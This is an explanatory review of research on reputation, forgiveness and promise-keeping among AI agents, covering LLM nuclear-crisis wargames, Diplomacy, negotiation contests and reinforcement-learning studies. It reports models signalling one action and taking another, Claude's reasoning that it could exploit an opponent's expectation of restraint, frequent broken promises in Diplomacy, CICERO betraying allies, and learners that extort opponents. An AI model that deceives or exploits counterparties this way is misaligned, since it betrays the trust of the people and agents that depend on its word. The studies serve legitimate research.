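In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested leniency in newer models than those in the 20-round game. They paired each model with a copy of itself and told both copies how a previous round had ended, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy could send a short apology. In one version, it could also compensate the other by taking on some of the other's penalty points. Both copies saw the messages and any compensation, then chose their next move.

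The table shows the results for the version with compensation. The second column counts victims in either seat, while the last two columns cover only one seat.

| Model | Victims that defected next | Exploiters that paid compensation | Compensated cases that led to mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 60 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 of 60 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
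| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 of 60 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

An exploiter could therefore expect retaliation in 3% of cases or 98%, depending on the model. All eight Gemini 3.1 Pro victims that received compensation cooperated, but 18 of the 22 that received only an apology defected, even though every one of those apologisers went on to cooperate. Mistral's victims showed no comparable difference. The models chose when to apologise and pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues can't say whether compensation caused the cooperation.

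Whether an apology, like other assurances, predicted cooperation depended on the model. In the version without compensation, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated about 73% of the time after defecting and apologising, but 41% of the time after defecting without an apology. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it did not. Some failures may come from confusion rather than bad faith. Claude sometimes proposed that both sides "cooperate" by choosing the option that was actually defection, so its retaliation figures probably include some misunderstandings. Each model faced only copies of itself, so the results don't show how forgiving it would be towards a different model.

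### Making a model more forgiving

A developer might try to give an agent a reputation for leniency by changing the model. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They had it answer the same questions in a forgiving and an unforgiving way, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets of answers. They then added that difference to the model's activity, at varying strengths, while it played games in which a partner had wronged it.

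As the steering got stronger, another model rated the answers as more forgiving. But the choices became less forgiving in three kinds of game. One was a trust game in which the model decided how much of $100 to send to a partner that had betrayed it before. When strongly steered, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent about $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and focus on what both could gain.

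The same method worked better for altruism. When the model could give any part of $100 to a partner who had no say, steering raised its average gift from $15 to $55. Giving money away is clearly generous, but "restoring trust" can mean either trusting again at once or making the partner earn it. The experiment used one small model and an automated judge, so other models may behave differently. But a counterparty that judged this model by its tone would have expected more leniency than it received.

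## Crises, negotiations and tournaments between language models

Unlike a scripted opponent, a language model can notice that another model is soft and start taking advantage of it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied this by having three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. He recorded what each model announced, did and expected the other to do.

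### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against itself. The two fictional powers, State Alpha and State Beta, faced a crisis such as a race for minerals, a test of alliances or reports of a coming first strike. Alpha had more nuclear weapons, and Beta had the larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal stating what it intended to do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's signal and action only after the turn was over.

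The models picked their actions from 30 verbal descriptions. Each had a number that the models didn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for nuclear war against cities. Returning to pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

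Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, the one with more territory won. The table excludes games between copies of the same model from the wins but includes them in the last two columns.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions that matched signals | Ratings of its resolve as highly credible |
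|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 26% |

### What GPT-5.2's restraint brought it

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and practised it. It also made threats that it didn't carry out. Across the whole tournament it issued 241 explicit conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having earned credibility for passivity. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it kept losing ground without changing course.

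The decision formula predicts this result for a lenient agent. Each time GPT-5.2 did not retaliate against an attack, its opponents had reason to lower their estimate of r, the chance of harm if they resisted. They learned nothing about m, the chance of harm if they yielded, because none of them ever yielded. GPT-5.2 therefore had a reputation for restraint only toward opponents who resisted.

Restraint did work when both sides practised it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The game between two copies of Claude turned nuclear by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. These are single games, but they suggest that restraint hurt GPT-5.2 so much because of the opponents it faced.

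GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one race for minerals, it was behind Claude on the final turn and reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover. Claude expected another conventional operation, noting that for five turns GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it signalled. GPT-5.2 launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won by a knockout.

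The longest build-up came in a game against Gemini with a limit of 20 turns, in which each side read that the other meant to overthrow its government. Payne describes GPT-5.2's first 18 turns as a pattern of restraint, though only by the standards of this game. The last three turns went as follows:

| Turn | What GPT-5.2 signalled | What GPT-5.2 chose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) | As chosen |
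| 18 | A direct nuclear threat (350) | A conventional assault (80) | As chosen |
| 19 | Multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725) | Full nuclear war (1000) |

Before turn 19, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it signalled, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 was losing on territory and expected a larger nuclear attack from Gemini. It instead chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets.

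A simulated accident then turned those strikes into full nuclear war. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of moving up by one to three steps, and only the side that had taken the action knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen to launch nuclear strikes on Gemini but not to destroy its cities. The same rule raised GPT-5.2's final move in another game from 950 to 1000. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only escalate a crisis and that they produced two of the three full nuclear wars, while Gemini chose the third.

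Payne says that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but leaves open whether it meant to. The reasoning he quotes from turn 19 is about imminent defeat and Gemini's likely attack, and doesn't mention exploiting Gemini's expectations. GPT-5.2's signal on that turn was also accurate, though Gemini could not see it in time. Gemini wrongly assumed that GPT-5.2's conduct from the middle of the game would continue to the end. Under the theory of promises, that assumption is unsafe because an opportunist has less reason to protect its record as the last round approaches. GPT-5.2 had also defected in the last round against generous scripted opponents.

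The contrast between games with and without deadlines rests on only 12 games against other models. GPT-5.2 won six of the eight with a deadline and lost all four without one. If its six losses had fallen at random, they would have included all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the stories that came with the deadlines could also explain the difference. The first-strike scenario included the statement that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and the scenario about overthrowing governments included an instruction to consider all options. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the stories. But he reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario when the simulation did not enforce its deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

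### Claude's reliability and Gemini's unpredictability

Claude benefited more from its record than GPT-5.2 did. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once it moved into the nuclear range, 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had signalled. Accidents could explain only a small part of that, since they affected at most 15% of nuclear actions. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's own summary of the study, quotes Claude's reasoning before one such escalation, which did describe its record as something to exploit: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses".

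A counterparty that had trusted Claude on small matters was therefore poorly prepared to judge it on large ones. But Claude's wins don't show how much the deception helped, because the scoring rewarded whichever side escalated further, whether or not the other side expected it. Claude threatened to destroy cities in most of its games but never chose full nuclear war.

Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and when they didn't match, they were about as likely to be milder as harsher. It called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", but the reputation didn't serve it well, since it won four games and lost eight. Some of this was probably role-play, because the briefing described State Beta's leader as unpredictable, and Claude used similar language about itself when it played that part.

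The simulation also made a bad record last longer than a good one. Each turn, models saw their opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, but major betrayals stayed visible for ten turns or more. An accident could look like a betrayal, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none did, and models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. An agent that intended to be restrained could therefore gain a reputation for treachery by accident.

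### Why no reputation could win a surrender

The list of actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of them, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times.

Claude's aggression, GPT-5.2's leniency and Gemini's erratic conduct each drew zero concessions, so the games can't show which was most effective at winning them. They also can't show how a reputation for sparing those who yield would have worked, because no model had the chance to earn one.

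A weaker measure is how often the opponent chose a less extreme action on the turn after a threat. This happened after 27% of the 285 conditional threats. The rate was 29% for Claude's threats and 27% for GPT-5.2's, although Claude's opponents had far more reason to take its threats seriously. Payne doesn't compare these rates with how often opponents chose a less extreme action when they hadn't been threatened, so the threats may not have caused the change.

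The rules gave models little reason to concede. A state lost the game whether it surrendered or suffered a knockout, and the scoring didn't reward a loser for sparing its population. V was therefore at least as large as H in the decision formula, and in that case no reputation can make yielding worthwhile. A state lost little territory by making small concessions, but it gained nothing either, because the game had no way to record a settlement.

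The scenarios added to this effect. In one, backing down would cause allies to defect one after another. In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership. A model that accepted these premises had to assume that m was high, however well its opponent had behaved.

Payne suggests two possible causes. Training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear wargames, blame the texts that models learn from. They note that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments add to the imbalance by publicly overstating how willing they are to use their nuclear weapons.

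Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people find helpful and harmless. A Stanford HAI policy brief on an earlier set of wargames offers some support, reporting that the most escalatory of five models was the only one without such training. But GPT-5.2's conduct under deadlines suggests that this training leaves a model slower to escalate but still willing to.

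### Changed instructions and newer models

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, comes closest to repeating Payne's experiment with different instructions. AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. They set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

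League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge they can't tell whether the missing goals or the free choice of moves kept the first two peaceful. Still, the result weakens the idea that language models can't back down from a conflict. Earlier wargames by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues are consistent with either explanation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that those games offered 27 preset moves over a 14-day crisis and that none of the models de-escalated.

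Framing also affects newer models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a crisis over the sovereignty of Greenland. When the text presented the situation in terms of coercion, the share of escalatory choices rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. It rose for all eight models, including the least escalatory, Claude Opus 4.7.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether models would spare an opponent that could not hit back. The models advised a nuclear power in the last round of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons. The prompt told them that the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often four of the nine models recommended a nuclear launch in English, over 30 runs in each situation.

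| Model | Losing, and could win only by launching | Level with the opponent | Certain to win without launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2, the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games, destroyed a beaten opponent every time. Launching ensured victory at no risk, and there was no later round in which anyone could hold it against the model. A counterparty that had seen only GPT-5.2's patience in a long crisis would have had no warning that it would do this.

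The language a model reasoned in also mattered. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt about the contest it was certain to win. The model launched in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English, but in only 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in all four languages tested. For some models, then, a record of restraint in one language may not reliably predict behavior in another.

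A model may give different advice when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 76 crises, putting each question five times with the options in random order. ERNIE 4.5 recommended a nuclear threat or strike least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM-4.7 most often, in 23%. But all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A counterparty could therefore know a model's average rate and still misjudge what it would do in a particular crisis or for a particular client.

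### Cooperative models among hostile ones

Before the crisis games, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with older models from the same three developers, described in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). In these tournaments, players that score well become more common and those that score badly die out. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models cooperated a great deal, which proved catastrophic in hostile populations. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, while Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly.

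A simple example shows why a hostile population punishes leniency in particular. Suppose that half the players use tit-for-tat and half always defect, that matches are long, and that the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The averages per round are then roughly:

| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 2 |
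| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unconditional cooperator does worse than tit-for-tat only because it keeps cooperating with players that defect. Both strategies do better than the constant defector because they don't defect against partners that cooperate. As tit-for-tat players become rarer, the cooperator's average score falls towards zero, and it drops below the defector's once tit-for-tat players make up less than a third of the population. OpenAI's models were not necessarily as forgiving as the unconditional cooperator, but the example shows how a trait that does well among reciprocators can be disastrous elsewhere.

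Payne sees the same characters in both studies, with OpenAI's models cooperative, Google's ruthless and Anthropic's adaptable. The match is loose, since GPT-5.2 was restrained only while it had time left, and Gemini's ruthlessness in the crisis games often took the form of inconsistency. However, the models' written reasoning in the tournaments referred to how long a match might last and what kind of opponent they faced, and both factors also mattered in the crisis games.

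### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests promises more directly than the crisis games or the prisoner's dilemma. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time. They need each other's help to advance, but the rules don't require them to keep their agreements.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had a range of language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, and compared their promises with their moves. The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or to stay neutral more often. The higher rate for neutrality may not be much reassurance to counterparties, because the paper suggests that models tend to promise what they can easily keep, and staying neutral is easy for a player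 that had no plan to attack. Models also betrayed their immediate neighbours more often than other players, so assurances were least reliable for the counterparties who most needed them, those a model could most readily attack.

Trusting an older system, CICERO, could put a human player at a disadvantage. Meta presented CICERO, which combined a language model with a separate planning system, in 2022 and described it as largely honest and helpful. *AI Deception* (2023) collects examples from its games that suggest otherwise. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area between them free of forces, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game it conspired with Germany from the start to trick England. CICERO had more than twice the territory of the runner-up in the final scoring, but it also planned its moves well, so dishonesty doesn't fully explain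 its success.

### A warm manner and a reputation that lasts

In most business dealings, unlike in Diplomacy, both sides can gain from an agreement. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports a large competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with each other. A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth was an important predictor of success. Dominant agents claimed a larger share of the value when they reached an agreement, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes.

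The result doesn't show that mercy benefits an agent. A friendly agent can still concede little, and one small model became less generous as its tone became more forgiving. The competition's entrants also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways.

Warmth and dominance in this competition were styles that the other side discovered during the negotiation. A reputation comes from earlier dealings, and its effect can be quite different. In the experiments with people described earlier, negotiators made concessions to an angry counterpart but became guarded with one who had a known reputation for toughness.

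AI agents make it easier to study the two separately. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent can combine great warmth with great dominance, which few people manage, and keep it up even against a hostile counterpart. It can then start its next negotiation with the same profile. This makes its style easier to predict than a person's, as long as nobody changes the model or its instructions. But if a counterparty punishes an agent for bargaining ruthlessly, the agent won't learn from it unless the lesson reaches the person or company that writes its instructions, or a record that the agent consults.

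Payne's models had no such record. They knew each other only as the leaders of State Alpha and State Beta, and the reminders of past conduct covered only the current game. Every opponent of GPT-5.2 therefore had to judge it by that game alone, and several concluded late in a game that its restraint would continue. An opponent that had seen the results of earlier games would have known that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons whenever there was a deadline. It might then have treated 18 quiet turns as a reason to prepare for an attack.

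## How learning agents come to use reputation

The language models in Payne's crisis games could not carry what they learned about an opponent into the next game. Other researchers train much simpler agents over thousands of games, usually starting from random behavior, and check whether the agents learn to treat each other according to their records.

### Why independent learners defect

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought high rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once, so the best action for each keeps changing as the others learn. Independent or "naive" learners ignore this and treat the other agents as fixed parts of the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always scores higher in the current round, two such learners both end up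 defecting. Two copies of a small open language model also settled on mutual defection when Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained each to maximise its own score in 20-round games.

Learners can escape mutual defection if they see what happened in the last round and care enough about the next one. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this using the donation game, in which each agent can give up c to give the other a larger benefit b. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. The agents weighted each round by γ relative to the one before, like d in the theory of promises. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, agents that began by always defecting learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both agents made the same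 choice in the last round and defects otherwise.

If one of two agents with this strategy cheats, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. The cheater saves c once and loses b − c a round later, so cheating leaves it worse off when γ(b − c) is greater than c. A strategy that never forgives proved fragile, because learning agents sometimes try random actions and a single random defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat wasn't stable either, because a patient agent facing it does best by always cooperating and so stops retaliating itself.

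### How a community judges mercy

In a large population, two agents may never meet twice. Cooperation then depends on indirect reciprocity, which means treating someone according to how they have treated others. Each agent has good or bad standing, and an assessment rule decides how its latest act changes that standing. Three well-known rules disagree about mercy:

- Under image scoring, helping anyone earns good standing and refusing anyone earns bad standing.
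- Under stern judging, an agent earns good standing by helping those in good standing and refusing those in bad standing. Doing the opposite earns bad standing.
- Under simple standing, an agent earns bad standing only by refusing someone in good standing.

Suppose B has bad standing after refusing to help someone who deserved it. A can help B or refuse. C then has the same choice with A, and D with C. C and D help only those in good standing. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 5 to the recipient. The table shows what happens in each meeting under each rule, and adds up the points A loses and gains.

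| Rule | If A refuses B | A's total | If A helps B | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | A loses standing, C refuses A and loses standing, D refuses C and loses standing | 0 | A keeps standing, C helps A, D helps C | 4 |
| Stern judging | A keeps standing, C helps A, D helps C | 5 | A loses standing, C refuses A but keeps standing, D helps C | −1 |
| Simple standing | A keeps standing, C helps A, D helps C | 5 | A keeps standing, C helps A, D helps C | 4 |

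Under image scoring, agent A gains by helping an offender, and if A refuses, the penalty spreads to agents who have done nothing wrong. Under stern judging, A loses 6 by giving the same help. Under simple standing, A loses only what it spends on the help. The public score that Jung and colleagues gave their language models worked like image scoring, so it could not distinguish an agent that punished cheats from one that cheated.

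All three rules give A good standing for helping someone in good standing and bad standing for refusing. They also let B recover by helping someone in good standing, after which anyone who refuses B loses standing. If helping those in good standing corresponds to restraint after compliance, and helping offenders corresponds to leniency, then restraint after compliance earns a good reputation under all three rules, while the reward for leniency depends on which rule the community uses.

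Geng and colleagues calculated when learners will pay to keep a good name under image scoring. An agent that refuses someone in good standing saves c. In the next round, its new partner sees its bad standing with probability q and withholds help worth b. The agent therefore does better by helping when:

γqb > c

With b = 5, c = 1 and partners seeing an agent's standing 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the agent's patience, γ, must exceed about 0.22. If partners saw its standing only 20% of the time, no amount of patience would be enough. In a simulation of 100 agents with q at 0.9, agents that began by always defecting learned to help those in good standing. The researchers had fixed them to refuse anyone in bad standing, so they didn't have to learn that part.

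Geng and colleagues also tested the "leading eight", a group of rules and matching strategies that the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in 2006. Under all eight, helping an agent in good standing is good, refusing to help one is bad, and an agent in good standing can refuse an offender without losing that standing. The rules differ on other points, including whether helping an offender is good or bad. Stern judging and simple standing are both in the group. When everyone can see everyone's standing, all eight can sustain cooperation if γ exceeds c/b. A community can therefore cooperate whether or not it approves of helping offenders, as long as it accepts refusing them as justified.

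### Agents that learn to rate their neighbours

In these models, the researchers choose the assessment rule. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn how to rate each other, with a method called Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). They placed 400 agents on a grid, and each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. A defector earned T from a cooperator, who received S. Every agent had two small neural networks, one for choosing moves and one for rating neighbours. Training repeated four steps:

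1. Each agent sees its own reputation and its neighbours' reputations, then cooperates or defects with all four.
2. Each agent rates its neighbours from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation, P, is a running average of the ratings it receives.
3. The first network learns from the agent's payoffs, after the program multiplies them by β + (1 − β)P. An agent with a perfect reputation feels its whole payoff, and one with a reputation of 0 feels only the share β.
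4. The agents play again with their updated behavior. The second network learns to give ratings that lead neighbours to treat the agent better, with a small penalty for disagreeing with other raters.

Both networks used proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much behavior can change in one update. Training ran for 10,000 episodes of 20 rounds each. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end.

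| Agents | T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | T = 1.3, S = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without reputations | 0% | 0% |
| See reputations, but rewards are unchanged | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was enough to make agents cooperate when the temptation to defect was weak, but when it was stronger, they cooperated only if reputation also changed what they learned from their payoffs. The agents came to rate harshly, giving defectors less than 0.1 on average but cooperators only about 0.75 in the hardest case.

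In that case, T was 1.37 and S was −0.33. If β is 0.5, a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 gets an effective payoff of about 0.88 from another cooperator, while a defector with a reputation of 0.1 gets about 0.75 from exploiting one. Cooperating should therefore bring a higher payoff than defecting among cooperators, but a cooperator surrounded by defectors still loses in every game. As Ren and colleagues raised T from 1.30 to 1.37, agents found it harder to identify cooperators, the rewards for cooperating fell, and cooperators eventually died out.

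In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in LR2 that may contribute. LR2 scales an agent's losses as well as its gains by its reputation, so when a partner cheats a cooperator, the loss counts for more if the cooperator has a good reputation. With β at 0.5, a loss of 0.33 counts in full for an agent with a perfect reputation and at half its value for one with a reputation of 0.

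Cooperation can also collapse suddenly in other designs. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Emergence of cooperation*, 10,000 Q-learning agents gave more weight to their neighbours' payoffs when those neighbours had better reputations. The population could reach full cooperation when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was at most 1.42. At 1.47, runs with identical settings ended in either about 80% cooperation or universal defection, depending on the random starting conditions. Cooperation also required agents to learn slowly and give future payoffs a high weight. Fast learners overwrote their past experience and settled on whatever gave an immediate payoff.

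### Gossip and the treatment of offenders

Assessment rules work well only if everyone agrees about who is in good standing. Under stern judging, if A thinks B is an offender but C does not, C will condemn A for refusing to cooperate with B. Gossip can reduce such disagreements. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how far gossip travelled.

In the first experiment, 15 agents played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of five, which the program reshuffled before each of 1,000 rounds. An agent that saw another cooperate gave it a rating of +1. An agent that had cooperated and saw another defect gave it −1. Agents that had both defected did not rate each other, so the rule penalized exploiting a cooperator but not retaliating against a defector. Each agent mixed the new rating into its existing opinion, then averaged its opinions with those of every agent within a set distance. The program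 turned everyone's recent opinions of an agent into a reputation between −1 and 1 and added this to the agent's reward in every round.

The agents learned to defect when they had no reputations, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds when they did, however far the gossip spread. The size of the bonus explains much of this difference. An agent gained 1 a round by defecting but lost 2 by falling from the best reputation to the worst. The experiment shows that agents will protect a reputation that feeds directly into their rewards, but it is weaker evidence of how much they would value one that affected their rewards only through other agents' choices.

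The second experiment comes closer to a choice about mercy. In Harvest, ten agents gather apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby, and any agent can fire a beam that temporarily removes another from play. An agent lost reputation by eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view and gained it by leaving such an apple alone. It also lost reputation by firing at an agent in good standing. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation did not by itself change the shooter's reputation, so under this rule, as under simple standing, an agent could either punish or spare such an agent without losing reputation.

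Agents with reputations gathered more than 110 apples each and fired at each other less, while agents without reputations stripped the orchard and ended up with about 50 each. When gossip reached the whole population, agents gathered the most apples, left them growing longest and aimed their beams most accurately at agents with bad reputations, but they ended up with the least equal shares. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover. When gossip reached only nearby agents, the population kept most of the benefits without this inequality.

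If agents can't recover from a bad reputation, they have little reason to start cooperating. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, tested a rule that makes recovery easier. Badly regarded agents gained extra reputation when they cooperated, and well-regarded agents lost extra when they defected. Cooperation rose, and it rose further when badly regarded agents also experimented more with new actions. Because the rule changed both the gains and the losses, the result can't show which mattered more.

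### Reputation without a bonus

Song and colleagues removed the bonus. With their method, COOPER, agents learn both how to rate others and how to treat them from the game's payoffs alone. A good reputation therefore helps an agent only if it changes what others do. Each of ten agents combined its neighbours' opinions with its own last two dealings with a partner.

In one test, a single COOPER agent joined nine agents with fixed strategies. Two always cooperated and ignored reputation. Two defected unless their partner had a good reputation, and five copied their partner's last move but stopped cooperating if its reputation fell too low. The COOPER agent cooperated reliably with the seven that responded to reputation and slightly less with the two that always cooperated. Song and colleagues report that it exploited these two, but only mildly, because gossip about outright cheating would have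 led the others to stop cooperating with it.

In another test, the COOPER agent joined a population of agents that defected unless their partner had a good reputation. Without COOPER, these agents would have kept defecting. COOPER cooperated until its reputation passed their threshold and gave them good ratings when they cooperated in return, which led them to cooperate with each other. This process could start only because COOPER was willing to cooperate first at a loss.

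When all ten agents learned together, they cooperated, but by rules unfamiliar to human communities. In fully connected networks, agents tended to refuse partners they had recently helped and help those they had recently refused. A developer therefore can't assume that agents left to invent their own rule for judging others will reward an agent for showing mercy or keeping its word.

### Learners that shape their opponents

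A reputation influences others because they adjust their behavior to what they have seen. A harsher learner can exploit this adjustment through opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how the other side learns as well as for their immediate payoff.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, predicts how its own behavior will affect the opponent's next update, and takes this into account in its own update. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues extended the lookahead from about one of the opponent's updates to 100. Their method, M-FOS, treats each whole game as one move in a larger game and learns which moves bring the highest total payoff. *AI Finds A Way*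 (2026) describes these methods as spontaneously rediscovering strategies that game theorists already knew.

The table shows average scores per round in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other player scores −3.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
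| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then switched repeatedly between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. The learner's estimate of m, the chance of harm after yielding, always lagged behind M-FOS's current behavior, so it kept adjusting too late. The learner scored below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. When Lu and colleagues let an opponent see M-FOS's next strategy and choose the best reply, M-FOS learned something close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy and scored −0.71.

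The gains from harshness depended on the opponent and the training. The −0.73 against LOLA came from one of Lu and colleagues' two training methods. With the other, M-FOS and LOLA both scored close to −1, the score for mutual cooperation. In Chicken, where both players lose 100 in a head-on crash, LOLA forced naive learners to swerve and earned 0.94 a round. Two LOLA agents drove straight at each other and averaged −85.96. M-FOS also swerved for LOLA until the researchers let it choose its opening strategy. It then scored 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5, much as Schelling's first speaker wins by making a binding demand before anyone else.

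Mutual extortion can turn into cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that work like small language models, predicting what comes next from everything that has happened so far. The researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent against many random fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it faced and adapt within a single 100-round game.
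2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an opponent that adapts can be pushed into accepting an unfair share.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and both ended up cooperating.

Agents that faced a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners from the start also learned to cooperate. But agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers told them at the outset which strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner. These agents no longer needed to adapt during the game, so their opponents could not put pressure on them. The agents were told their opponent's type rather than its past conduct, but the result suggests that more information about an opponent doesn't always help cooperation.

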